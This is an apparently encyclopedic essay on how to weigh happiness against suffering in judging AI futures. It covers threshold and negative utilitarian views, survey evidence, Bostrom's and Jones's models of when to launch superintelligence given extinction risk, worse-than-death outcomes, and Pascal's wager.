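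His first main premise is that some number of lives of unrelieved torment, perhaps ten billion, would be worse than any number of lives that are almost worth living. The second is that however many wonderful lives we add to the world, adding enough slightly bad lives too would make the world worse than adding nobody. He also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the ranking is consistent (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C), and that it doesn't depend on people the choice doesn't affect.

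Suppose one tormented life were no worse than a thousand slightly bad ones. Two tormented lives would then be no worse than 2,000 slightly bad ones, and ten billion would be no worse than ten trillion. The first premise rules that out, and the same argument works for any number in place of a thousand. A single tormented life must therefore be worse than any number of slightly bad lives.

Suppose a trillion blissful lives were added to the world. By the second premise, also adding some number of slightly bad lives, say a quadrillion, would make the whole addition bad. But one tormented life is worse than that quadrillion, so adding a trillion blissful lives and one tormented life is worse than adding nobody. The same is true for any number of blissful lives.

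Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to give up a premise. Mogensen thinks it plausible that we can't rank every pair of populations, but even without assuming that we can, the argument still shows that some fixed number of tormented lives, such as ten billion, outweighs any amount of bliss. Ten billion would be one in a billion billion of the 10²⁸ future people expected on one estimate he cites. Without the premise that unaffected people can't change the ranking, the case for having a child might depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Giving up the first main premise means accepting that ten billion people in torment could be better than a vast number of people whose lives are nearly worth living.

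The second main premise seems the easiest to give up. Some lives might be so good, because of their meaning or autonomy, that no number of slightly bad lives could outweigh them. This would matter a great deal if AI created enormous numbers of digital workers, most of them slightly uncomfortable. If the second premise is true, enough of these workers would make any flourishing civilisation a mistake, but if it is false, perhaps no number would.

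People sometimes defend the threshold directly by citing Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child in a cellar. Many readers sympathise with the citizens who leave. Mogensen thinks the story is weak evidence, because readers may be reacting to the wrong done to the child rather than judging that the city is worse than nothing. He instead imagines that the child lives in a far-off country and that the city doesn't benefit from her misery, though rescuing her would still destroy its happiness. His own reaction then goes away, but others report that theirs remains.

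The standard objection to thresholds is that suffering comes in degrees. *Against Negative Utilitarianism* gives the example of someone scalded by boiling water. If we lower the temperature little by little, the scald eventually becomes a slight inconvenience. Ord argues that if each level of pain is only finitely worse than the next one down, then agony is only finitely worse than a pinprick. Since enough happiness can outweigh a pinprick, enough of it can outweigh agony. Someone who believes in a threshold must say that at some point a barely noticeable increase in pain makes it infinitely worse, or reject another step in the argument.

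Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, shows that arguments of this kind can go wrong. He mainly targets Parfit's argument about happy populations, but his reasoning also covers miserable ones. A million people in pain of intensity 100 might be less bad than a larger number at 75, which might be less bad than a still larger number at 62.5, and so on, with each step halving the remaining distance to 50. The intensity keeps falling but never reaches 50, let alone the level of a pinprick. So even if larger numbers can make up for some small reduction in pain at every level, it doesn't follow that enough pinpricks would be worse than the agony.

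Ord can insist on equal steps, which would reach the pinprick. The defender of a threshold must then say that larger numbers can't make up for the step that crosses 50. Broome replies that our intuitions can't reliably distinguish "at every level, some small step works" from "some small step works at every level". This avoids the contradiction, but it gives no reason to believe that a threshold exists, or any idea of where it would be.

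Knutsson (2016), in *Thoughts on Ord’s “Why I’m not a negative utilitarian”*, suggests another solution, in which each extra unit of happiness adds less value than the last. If the first unit is worth 1, the second ½, the third ¼ and so on, the total never reaches 2, so no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering worse than −2. But then a galaxy of happy people would be worth hardly more than a handful, which many people would find as strange as the threshold.

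### Negative utilitarianism and the end of the world

Strict negative utilitarians count only suffering. Their argument starts from the idea that a lack of happiness is not a problem for anyone. For example, Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*, thinks it would be unreasonable to call a lifeless planet a disaster. If happiness also has no positive value of its own, and the right act is the one with the best outcome, then the right act is always the one that leaves the least suffering.

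Ord imagines a utopia without any suffering that is about to lose nearly all its joy, leaving its people with no pleasures beyond muzak and potatoes. A strict negative utilitarian would be indifferent to this loss. Using happiness to break ties between outcomes with equal suffering would fix that case, but the theory would still require sacrificing the whole utopia to prevent one prick from a rose thorn.

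The most famous objection to negative utilitarianism comes from the philosopher R. N. Smart, who argued that a negative utilitarian should welcome a painless end to all life because it would reduce future suffering to zero. He thought they should welcome even a violent end, since it would cause less suffering than everyday life would if the world went on. Popper, whose remarks inspired the theory, replied that he had only meant a rule of thumb for public policy, to use alongside tolerance and resistance to tyranny. His reply defends his own position but doesn't answer Smart's objection to the theory.

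Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism has the same problem. If a superintelligence could painlessly replace humanity with a larger number of happier digital minds, a classical utilitarian would have to call it an improvement. This is a fair answer to classical utilitarians, but not to anyone who rejects both theories. The problem also arises in more cases for strict negative utilitarians, who favour a painless end to the world if even one being would otherwise suffer. Classical utilitarians favour ending the world only if the future would be bad on balance or something better would take its place.

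The threshold view has better defences. Mogensen notes that the threshold could be so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever fall below it. He also stresses that a ranking of outcomes is not a theory of what people may do, so someone can believe that an empty world would be better and still hold that killing is wrong, or that we have other reasons to preserve humanity. These defences make the view less dangerous but don't change its ranking. If one person in each century fell below the threshold, a flourishing civilisation would still, on this view, be worse than its painless disappearance, and I suspect this is enough to put most people off.

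None of this makes reckless AI development attractive to a negative utilitarian, because an AI that killed everyone might still go on to create astronomical suffering.

### Relieving suffering and creating happiness

Curing disease and ending hunger reduce suffering. Someone who gives pain ten times the usual weight must also give ten times the usual weight to relieving it, so a suffering-focused ethics can count for AI as well as against it.

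When a disease kills someone, strict negative utilitarians would count the illness, the pain of dying and the family's grief, but not the happy years the person missed, which DALYs do include. On this view, cures for migraine or depression would keep their full value, but a drug that let healthy people live to 150 would lose most of its value. Ord adds that if ordinary lives contain more suffering than happiness, as some negative utilitarians believe, then saving lives does harm, a conclusion he considers absurd.

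The same distinction applies to the harms, since an AI-backed tyranny could make life unbearable for people who would exist anyway or create new beings to torment. If creating miserable beings is bad but creating happy ones is merely neutral, even a vast number of new digital minds could make things worse but not better. Nearly all of AI's benefits would then have to come from relief to people, and perhaps animals, who will exist anyway.

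Knutsson's 2025 paper uses a similar distinction to compare four things that people call risks or disasters: serious illness and other "personal disasters", astronomical suffering, extinction, and the absence of future happiness. He considers them together because reducing one can increase another. His central idea is the "pure benefit", a benefit that doesn't reduce anything bad. Driving a little too fast to save an injured stranger from chronic pain may be right, even though it slightly endangers pedestrians, but doing so to make someone's pleasure more intense is much harder to justify.

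He thinks imposing a risk is especially wrong if the harm could be extreme, the victims haven't consented, the benefit goes to someone else and the person deciding gains from it. Curing joint pain in older people does well by this test, because they exist anyway and their recovery creates few new dangers. Settling space to create vast numbers of happy beings does badly, because the beings who would suffer if it went wrong can't consent and wouldn't be the same individuals who would be happy if it went well.

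Knutsson gives extinction no special status. He divides its badness into billions of personal disasters and the absence of future happiness, and he doesn't regard the second as a disaster. In his view, ten billion deaths are worse than ten million because more people die, and it doesn't matter in itself that nobody is left. Parfit thought nearly the opposite. Knutsson would limit efforts to prevent extinction to those that reduce the risk of large-scale severe suffering, or at least don't increase it. Preventing great wars would qualify, as would some AI safety mechanisms.

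A weakness of the test is that almost every large choice fails its consent requirement. Future people can't agree to a world with or without superintelligence, and patients who die waiting for a cure haven't agreed to the delay. Knutsson suggests that failing to act may count as less of an imposition, though he doesn't rely on this. His strongest objection also doesn't apply to cures, because they are not pure benefits. The case is closer to the drive to the hospital, where it matters how much extra danger the driver creates and whether a slower route would get there in time.

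### What people answer in surveys

The most careful evidence on how much happiness ordinary people think it takes to outweigh suffering comes from *Population ethical intuitions* by Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022). They asked Americans to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some always happy and the rest always unhappy, and to say what percentage must be happy for the world's existence to be better than its non-existence. In the first study, the happy people felt as if they were falling in love and the unhappy ones as if they were being tortured. In a later study, the researchers used a scale from −100 to +100, and in the last one they told participants that the happiness and suffering were exactly equally intense.

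| Happy people's experience | Unhappy people's experience | Average share that must be happy | Happy people per unhappy person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like falling in love | Like being tortured | 75.6% | 3.1 |
| Extreme happiness | Extreme suffering | 72.0% | 2.6 |
| Mild happiness | Extreme suffering | 82.0% | 4.5 |
| Mild happiness | Mild suffering | 64.6% | 1.8 |
| Mild happiness | Mild suffering, stated to be equally intense | 61.8% | 1.6 |

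In the last study, the most common answer was 51 per cent, and 37 per cent of participants said 50 or 51. Much of the extra weight people seem to give suffering therefore probably comes from imagining it as more intense than the happiness. But the equal-intensity study used only mild experiences, and people may think differently about ecstasy and agony.

The averages also hide the most important disagreement, which is whether any amount of happiness can outweigh torture. Someone who thinks none can would have to answer 100 per cent. If another person answers 51 per cent, the average is 75.5 per cent, which looks like an exchange rate of about three to one, although neither person believes in that rate.

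Other surveys found more people who refuse any trade. Caviola and colleagues describe a pilot study in which 14 people could press an imaginary button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and someone else ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. All 14 refused, and none would have pressed it for less than 800 minutes of pleasure. When the pleasure went to ten other people instead, all but one said that no number of people would be enough. But people can refuse to hurt someone even if they don't think the resulting world would be worse.

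A survey of 99 people avoids this problem by asking whether they would accept a minute of extreme suffering in return for extra happy years in their own lives. About 45 per cent said no number of years would be enough, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*. The sample was small, but the result challenges the classical utilitarian's appeal to everyday choices, because people who willingly run for a bus may still refuse extreme suffering for any amount of happiness, even within their own lives.

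Caviola and colleagues also tested whether people care about creating happiness. They asked 157 participants to imagine a world of a million people in a neutral state and rate the effect of adding one more, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). Adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 on average, and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08. Both scores are about equally far from the midpoint of 4, so participants apparently didn't think that creating happy people is neutral. Stijn Bruers, an evaluator quoted in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, has only weak confidence in this result because he expects the answers to depend on which populations people can choose between. Participants also couldn't use a seven-point scale to indicate that adding the unhappy person was, say, a thousand times worse than adding the happy person was good.

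### One future at different exchange rates

Suppose an advanced AI would spare existing people 30 billion years of suffering, add 1,000 billion years of happiness in new lives, and cause 50 billion years of suffering among digital workers. These numbers are invented, and all the years are equally intense. The exchange rate *k* applies to both the suffering relieved and the suffering caused, so the net value in billions of units is 1,000 + 30*k* − 50*k*, or 1,000 − 20*k*.

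| Position | Exchange rate | Value (billions of units) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | 1 | 980 | Good |
| Close to the average in the "falling in love" study | 3 | 940 | Good |
| Heavier weight on suffering | 50 | 0 | Neutral |
| Very heavy weight on suffering | 100 | −1,000 | Bad |
| Threshold view, if all this suffering is beyond the threshold | No finite rate | No finite value | Bad |
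| Strict negative utilitarianism | Happiness doesn't count | 30 − 50 = −20 | Bad |

The future goes from good to bad at an exchange rate of 50. Without the cures, it would do so at 20, so the relief makes the future acceptable to many more people. If the cures spared people 60 billion years of suffering instead of 30 billion, the future would be good at every exchange rate, and even a strict negative utilitarian would want it. But for someone who sees no value in creating happy people, the original future is bad at any exchange rate, because the 1,000 billion happy years don't count and more suffering remains than the AI relieves.

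The intensity of the suffering can matter as much as a person's moral views. If the digital workers' suffering were ten times as intense as the illness, it would count as 500 billion units, and the verdict would change at an exchange rate of only about 2.1. Someone with an exchange rate of three would then reject a future they would otherwise have welcomed, even though their moral views were the same.

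## Weighing cures against death and against outcomes worse than death

Whether launching a superintelligence is worth the risk depends on the exchange rate between happiness and suffering, the probability of each outcome, how much longer and better people would live if the launch went well, and what would happen without it. Bostrom, who compares a launch to risky surgery for severe heart disease, has modeled this decision in detail. His model weighs cures against death but leaves out outcomes worse than death, which can be included by adding a term.

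### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, he assumes that people alive today would live another 40 years on average, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will stop ageing and that everyone will keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07 per cent a year, so people would live another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). He assumes that a failed launch would kill everyone at once.

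Let *x* be the probability of failure. A launch raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds when *x* is below 97.1 per cent. Even a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years.

The general condition is that the risk must be below

1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀).

Here m₀ is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (1 in 40), and m₁ is the yearly chance after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. With a constant death rate, life expectancy is 1 divided by that rate, so the fraction compares people's expected quality-adjusted years without a launch with those after a successful one. If life after the launch were twice as good, the threshold would rise from 97.1 to 98.6 per cent.

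The result depends almost entirely on stopping ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33 per cent. The experts on the LEAP panel expect rapid AI progress to add ten years to US life expectancy by 2100, compared with slow progress. That gain would put the threshold at 20 per cent (1 − 40 ÷ 50). Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents or let people keep backup copies of their minds. But even 14,000 years would only raise the threshold to 99.7 per cent.

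### How long to wait

A patient can also delay an operation in the hope that surgeons get better at it. In Bostrom's next model, safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying at the usual rate. Under his solution, the launch should happen once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r), where r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the launch should happen at a risk of 18.6 per cent.

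If the risk starts at 50 per cent, reaching that point takes 9.4 years, during which about a fifth of the people now alive would die. Average life expectancy would still be higher, at about 910 years compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. If research removes 90 per cent of the risk each year, 1.7 years is long enough. If it removes only 1 per cent a year, a year's wait lowers a 50 per cent risk by half a percentage point while 2.5 per cent of people die, so the model recommends launching at once. With no safety progress at all, it recommends launching even at a risk of 95 per cent. The longest waits come from a very high risk that falls slowly. (For a 95 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years, but his own formula gives about 31.)

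He then applies a discount rate of 3 per cent, so a year of life counts for less the further away it is. He also assumes that life after the launch is twice as good, and he allows for risk aversion, since few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately. The table shows his results when research removes 10 per cent of the risk each year. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

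| Version of the model | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% | Risk at launch, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 15% |
| Life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 25% |
| Risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 21% |

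Bostrom concludes that such changes leave the basic result intact. That seems right for the cases in the table, but less so when safety progress is slow. At a 3 per cent discount rate, 1,400 years of life are worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years without superintelligence are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching then falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. For a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, discounting alone changes the advice from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

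In the model, the prospect of a better life after launch justifies accepting more risk, but only up to a limit. With a 3 per cent discount rate and 10 per cent safety progress a year, launching immediately is never optimal at a risk above 34 per cent, even if life afterwards would be infinitely good. This is because a better life afterwards increases both what people lose by dying before the launch and what they lose if hurrying ruins it. The limit applies as long as waiting is possible and makes success more likely.

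Bostrom also considers giving priority to the worst-off, as many public policies do. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and many of them can't wait ten years for a safer one, so giving them extra weight favours an earlier date. What he calls the "full cup" view, that life beyond about 70 adds little value, favours a later date because the young would have the most to lose and the old little to gain. Bostrom rejects this view because people may be tired of frailty and loneliness rather than of life. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

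His argument about the worst-off holds only if they would share in the benefits. That is doubtful for the poor, many of whom die of diseases that cheap medicines can already prevent or treat.

### Fast development, then a short pause

The models described so far use a steady rate of safety improvement. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once developers have a system they could launch, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it in their research. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 per cent a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that. The first 1.3 years would cut a 20 per cent risk to about 10.5 per cent. The best pause is therefore often 1.3 years, although it can be over six years if the risk starts at 80 per cent or more.

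Now suppose the system is five years away, research removes 5 per cent of the risk each year until then, and developers can also choose how fast to build it. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best choice in the model is to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. If it starts at 95 per cent, the best choice is to take the full five years and then pause for another five. Bostrom uses the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" to sum up his advice.

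The advice to hurry depends on the assumed burst of safety progress once the system is finished. Without that burst, there would be no special reason to finish early. Stopping at the last moment might also be hard. By Bostrom's account, the leading developers are only a few months apart, so one that paused for 1.3 years would probably lose its lead unless its rivals paused too.

In another version of the model, developers don't know how risky their system is but can test it. The tests catch very dangerous systems more reliably than moderately dangerous ones. Developers should then launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In the five-year scenario, this policy delays the average launch from 1.3 to 3.2 years after the system is ready and lowers the average risk from 20.2 to 17.3 per cent. The policy only works if whoever is in charge would stop after a failed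 test.

A breakthrough against ageing that didn't require superintelligence would allow a longer wait. In one scenario, if the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 as soon as the system was ready, the best pause for a system with a 50 per cent risk would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years. AI tools that only do medical research could therefore weaken the case for a quick launch.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. It could drive development into secret military projects, or let computing power accumulate until progress resumes at a dangerous speed. Enforcing it might require totalitarian control, and a temporary ban might become permanent. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause now would probably end in an "AI winter", because progress depends on investment that would be hard to restart. That is a guess about investors, but it is one reason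 to prefer pausing late, once the system exists. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

### Jones's trade-off between growth and extinction

Economists have written little about existential risk from AI, and most of that work weighs the risk against economic growth, according to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025). The main precursor of Bostrom's model is *The AI Dilemma* (2024) by the economist Charles Jones. In the 2023 working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent a year, with a 1 per cent risk each year that it kills everyone. Society chooses how long to run the AI.

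Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as this ratio is below the growth rate divided by the risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the limit is 10. As people grow richer, an extra dollar means less to them, so a year of life is worth more dollars. The ratio therefore rises from 6, and society should stop when it reaches 10.

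How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with a number, γ (gamma). At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and society should run the AI for 40 years, making everyone 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. At γ = 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent instead of 1, the limit would be 5, which is already below 6, so society shouldn't run the AI at all.

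At γ = 2, welfare also has a ceiling. With Jones's numbers, the average American already has six-sevenths of the highest welfare that consumption could provide. Unlimited consumption could add only the last seventh, and ordinary growth would supply much of that anyway.

In a second model, the risk comes all at once when society adopts the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking for different benefits. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

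| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For γ of 2 or 3, Jones finds that a longer life justifies far more risk than infinite wealth does. He explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units" because both change how long people live, so the benefit of a longer life doesn't shrink as people get richer. This also explains why Bostrom's thresholds are so high, since his model includes a 35-fold increase in lifespan and no increase in consumption.

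In Jones's model, when γ is 1 or below, infinite consumption justifies any risk of extinction short of certainty. He finds this unappealing, which is one reason he prefers higher values of γ. At those values welfare has a ceiling, so even an enormous gain in consumption can't justify every risk. Jones also sets the value of being dead at zero and allows nothing lower, so his model doesn't show what would happen if welfare had a ceiling but no floor.

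Jones leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer. Houlden (2024) added this option in *‘The AI Dilemma’* and reported in 2025 that, with corrected code, a pause is the best choice in some cases. Slides by Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, list a follow-up paper on how much to spend on reducing the risk.

### Future people, consent and who gets the benefit

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's argument for speed abhorrent. His first objection, in *Full speed ahead!*, is that the argument counts only people alive today, although Bostrom made his name by arguing for the importance of future generations. Bostrom openly acknowledges this limit and leaves the impersonal analysis, which would also count future people, for later. Häggström replies that this lets Bostrom publish a reckless conclusion and then disown it as the mere result of a calculation,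 and that Bostrom is responsible for choosing which calculation to do first.

Suppose we care only about whether humanity survives. Suppose also that humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of dying out each year without superintelligence, and that a successful launch removes this danger entirely. Using 0.1 per cent in Bostrom's formula instead of the 2.5 per cent chance that a person dies lowers the acceptable risk at launch from 18.6 per cent to just under 1 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best wait before launch rises from eight months to 29 years.

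Concern for future people can also justify taking more risk. When Jones gives more weight to the future, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 falls from 7 to 3 per cent if AI brings only infinite consumption. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because everyone born later would live longer too. But this assumes that society must adopt the AI now or never. If it could get the same cures 30 years later at a much lower risk, future generations would lose almost nothing from the delay, and nearly all the harm would fall on people who died during it.

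Häggström also doubts that people want what Bostrom's model maximises. He thinks that if you asked ordinary people what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95 per cent or even 1 per cent. Many of them care about their grandchildren or about humanity's survival. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while the young might want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. This argument seems fair for living relatives, but it doesn't cover a wish for humanity to continue.

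Häggström's other main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The surgical analogy supports him, because a heart patient can refuse the operation, while no one could opt out of a launch in which a few developers act on 8.3 billion people. A defender of an early launch could answer that nobody has asked patients with fatal diseases to consent to a delay either. That is true, but most people think it is worse to expose someone to a new danger than to fail to rescue them from an existing one, at least when the stakes are similar.

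The distribution of deaths also makes no difference in the model. Bostrom notes that its "risk" can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each would therefore pass the simplest test, since it raises average life expectancy from 40 to 42 years. Hardly anyone would accept such a launch, yet a 97 per cent chance of killing everybody is arguably worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom claims only that life expectancy would rise, and his later models allow somewhat for risk aversion and the worst-off. The example still shows that a gain in average life expectancy can't justify a launch on its own.

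Finally, Bostrom sets aside "arcane" topics, including digital minds, infinite ethics, the possibility that we live in a simulation, aliens, and trade between superintelligences. He thinks these matter but would obscure simpler points. In a footnote he adds that if he included them, expected lifespan might be infinite both with and without superintelligence, so the two could not be compared. Leaving these topics out keeps the calculation manageable, but it also excludes most s-risks.

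### Adding an outcome worse than death

Some outcomes worse than death are easy to imagine. If medicine can keep a free person healthy for 1,400 years, a tyrant could use it to keep a prisoner alive for just as long, including someone alive today. Bostrom's model excludes this case because it requires the quality of life after the launch to be positive. He even suggests that the tolerable probability of a misaligned superintelligence might be as high as 100 per cent, since it might not kill everyone. But the possibility of survival is a reason to tolerate that risk only if the survivors' lives would be worth living.

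The following extension is this reference's own calculation. Suppose a launch has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and a probability *s* of a worse-than-death outcome for everyone. Otherwise people get 1,400 good years. Let the worse-than-death outcome be *k* times as bad as 1,400 good years are good. Death counts as zero, as in Bostrom's model, so the expected value of launching is

(0.9 − *s*) × 1,400 − *s* × *k* × 1,400.

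Without a launch, people get 40 years, so the launch has the higher expected value only if *s* is below (0.9 − 40 ÷ 1,400) ÷ (1 + *k*), or about 0.87 ÷ (1 + *k*).

| *k* | Highest acceptable probability of the worse-than-death outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 11,500 |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in a million |

At *k* = 10, for example, a 5 per cent chance of the worst outcome gives an expected value of 0.85 × 1,400 − 0.05 × 14,000 = 490 years, far more than 40. A 10 per cent chance gives −280 years, which is worse than everyone dying immediately.

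*k* depends on how intense the suffering is, how long it lasts, and how much each unit of it counts against a unit of happiness. If the British adults' valuation of the worst health state (−0.567) applied for 1,400 years, *k* would be 0.567 and the limit on *s* would be 56 per cent. If the suffering were ten times as intense as the happiness, and each unit of it counted ten times as much, *k* would be 100. Counting digital victims could make *k* far higher, though they wouldn't be among the existing people in Bostrom's model.

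Discounting reduces the effect of duration. At 3 per cent a year, even endless torment counts as at most 33 years of it, so *k* can't grow without limit just because the torment goes on, though it can still grow with the intensity or the number of victims. Discounting also reduces the value of the good outcome, so the 0.87 in the formula falls to 0.34 and the limits on *s* become stricter for any given *k*. The idea that agony matters less because it happens later is also hard to defend.

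### Where the worst outcome takes over

When *k* is small, this is ordinary weighing. At *k* = 10, a critic who puts the probability of the worst outcome at 15 per cent and an optimist who puts it at 2 per cent disagree about whether to launch, but they can argue about evidence, such as how stable dictatorships are. The chance of death and the length of a good life also matter.

At *k* = 100, a 1 per cent probability of the worst outcome is enough to make the expected value of launching negative, at −154 years. Removing the 10 per cent risk of death would raise it only to −14, so launching would still be a mistake. Halving the probability of the worst outcome instead would raise it to about 550.

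In Bostrom's model, the only effect of safety research is to reduce the chance of death, but research that led to a near miss could do great harm under these conditions. At *k* = 100, moving one percentage point of probability from death to the worst outcome removes 1,400 expected years, as many as a perfectly successful launch would provide.

The plausible range for *s* gives a rough idea of where the change happens. Daniel's remark that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than extinction from AI suggests about 1 per cent at the high end, and multiplying several uncertain conditions together gave about one in 15,000. Both figures are for s-risks in general, so they are only a loose guide to the fate of people now alive. With these two figures:

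- If *k* is below about 86, launching has the higher expected value at either probability.
- If *k* is between about 86 and 13,000, the answer depends on which probability is right.
- If *k* is above about 13,000, launching has the lower expected value at either probability.

In the top range, the quantities that Bostrom models hardly matter. Raising the risk of death from zero to 50 per cent lowers the term that is 0.87 in the formula from 0.97 to 0.47, a factor of only about two. Estimates of *s* differ by a factor of 150, and nobody knows how to put an upper limit on *k*. At *k* = 1,000,000, the chance that a launch leads to the worst outcome would need to be below about one in a million, and no survey or experiment could establish that.

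But a large *k* doesn't always count against launching. The calculation assumes that the worst outcome can't happen without a launch, but a tyrant might take permanent control using weaker AI, and a well-aligned superintelligence might prevent that. Suppose *k* is 1,000,000 and the probability of the worst outcome is 0.2 per cent without a launch and 0.1 per cent with one. Launching improves the expected outcome by about 1.4 million years per person, even if it has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone. If the two probabilities are swapped, launching is worse by about the same amount, even if it has no chance of killing anyone. In both cases, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody can measure, determines whether launching is better, unless there is a good reason to treat tiny probabilities differently when the stakes are enormous.

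## Pascal's wager with enormous stakes on both sides

Arguments in which one enormous stake outweighs everything else are much older than AI. The most famous is in the *Pensées* (1670), a collection of notes by the French mathematician Blaise Pascal published after his death. Pascal thought that reason couldn't settle whether God exists. But he argued that people have to live either as if God exists or as if he doesn't, so they should ask which is the better bet.

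### The wager as a decision table

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives the modern form of the bet, in which "wagering for God" means believing in God or doing things that might lead to belief, such as going to mass.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

The infinity is the value of salvation, and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite. For example, f₁ might be the value of a life with fewer pleasures than f₃. If *p* is the probability that God exists, the expected values are:

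- Wager for God: *p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × f₁ = ∞
- Wager against God: *p* × f₂ + (1 − *p*) × f₃ = a finite number

Any positive fraction of infinity is still infinity, and subtracting a finite loss doesn't reduce it. A one-in-a-million chance that God exists therefore supports the wager as well as an even chance does. The argument applies to everyone except people who assign God's existence a probability of exactly zero, or no probability at all.

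### Other gods and coin tosses

The best-known objection is that the table leaves out other gods. Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could use the same argument. J. L. Mackie added the Anabaptists, the Mormons and the worshippers of Kali and Odin. James Cargile showed that the list is endless, because for every number we can imagine a god who likes contemplating that number more than anything else.

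Defenders of Pascal reply that when several bets all have an infinite prize, we should pick the one most likely to win. They add that a perfect being is a simpler and more probable hypothesis than a god with a favourite number. This reply is reasonable, but it requires people to rank religions by how likely they are to be true. That gives up much of the wager's appeal, because Pascal's argument was supposed to work whatever the probabilities were.

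Antony Duff and Alan Hájek object that Pascal's conclusion doesn't follow even if his payoff table is right. If you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads, the expected value is ½ × ∞ + ½ × (a finite number), which is infinite. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, get the same result for someone who will wager for God only if their one-in-a-million lottery ticket wins. Hájek also points out that a person who ignores Pascal and goes out for a hamburger might end up religious one day. That small chance gives the hamburger trip infinite expected value too, and by the same reasoning every action is tied with wagering for God.

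Bradley Monton replied that if the coin lands tails, by the same reasoning you should toss it again, so you will wager for God sooner or later. But you may never wager if the chance of doing so shrinks with each try. If you roll a die with 4 sides, then one with 9, then 16 and so on, and wager only when you roll a one, there is a 50 per cent chance that you never will.

The coin-toss objection also applies to AI. If launching a superintelligence gives people some chance of endless bliss, the launch has infinite expected value. So does a worldwide ban, as long as there is some chance that somebody breaks it and succeeds.

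### Infinity minus infinity

Some readers of Pascal think the table should also include an infinite loss, because the damned suffer for ever. Suppose that launching a superintelligence has a one-in-a-thousand chance of endless bliss and a one-in-a-million chance of endless torment, with a finite result otherwise. The expected value is

0.001 × ∞ + 0.000001 × (−∞) + (a finite number) = ∞ − ∞.

Mathematicians leave ∞ − ∞ undefined. If it were 0, then (∞ + 1) − ∞ would be 1. But ∞ + 1 is still ∞, so the two expressions must be equal, and 0 would equal 1.

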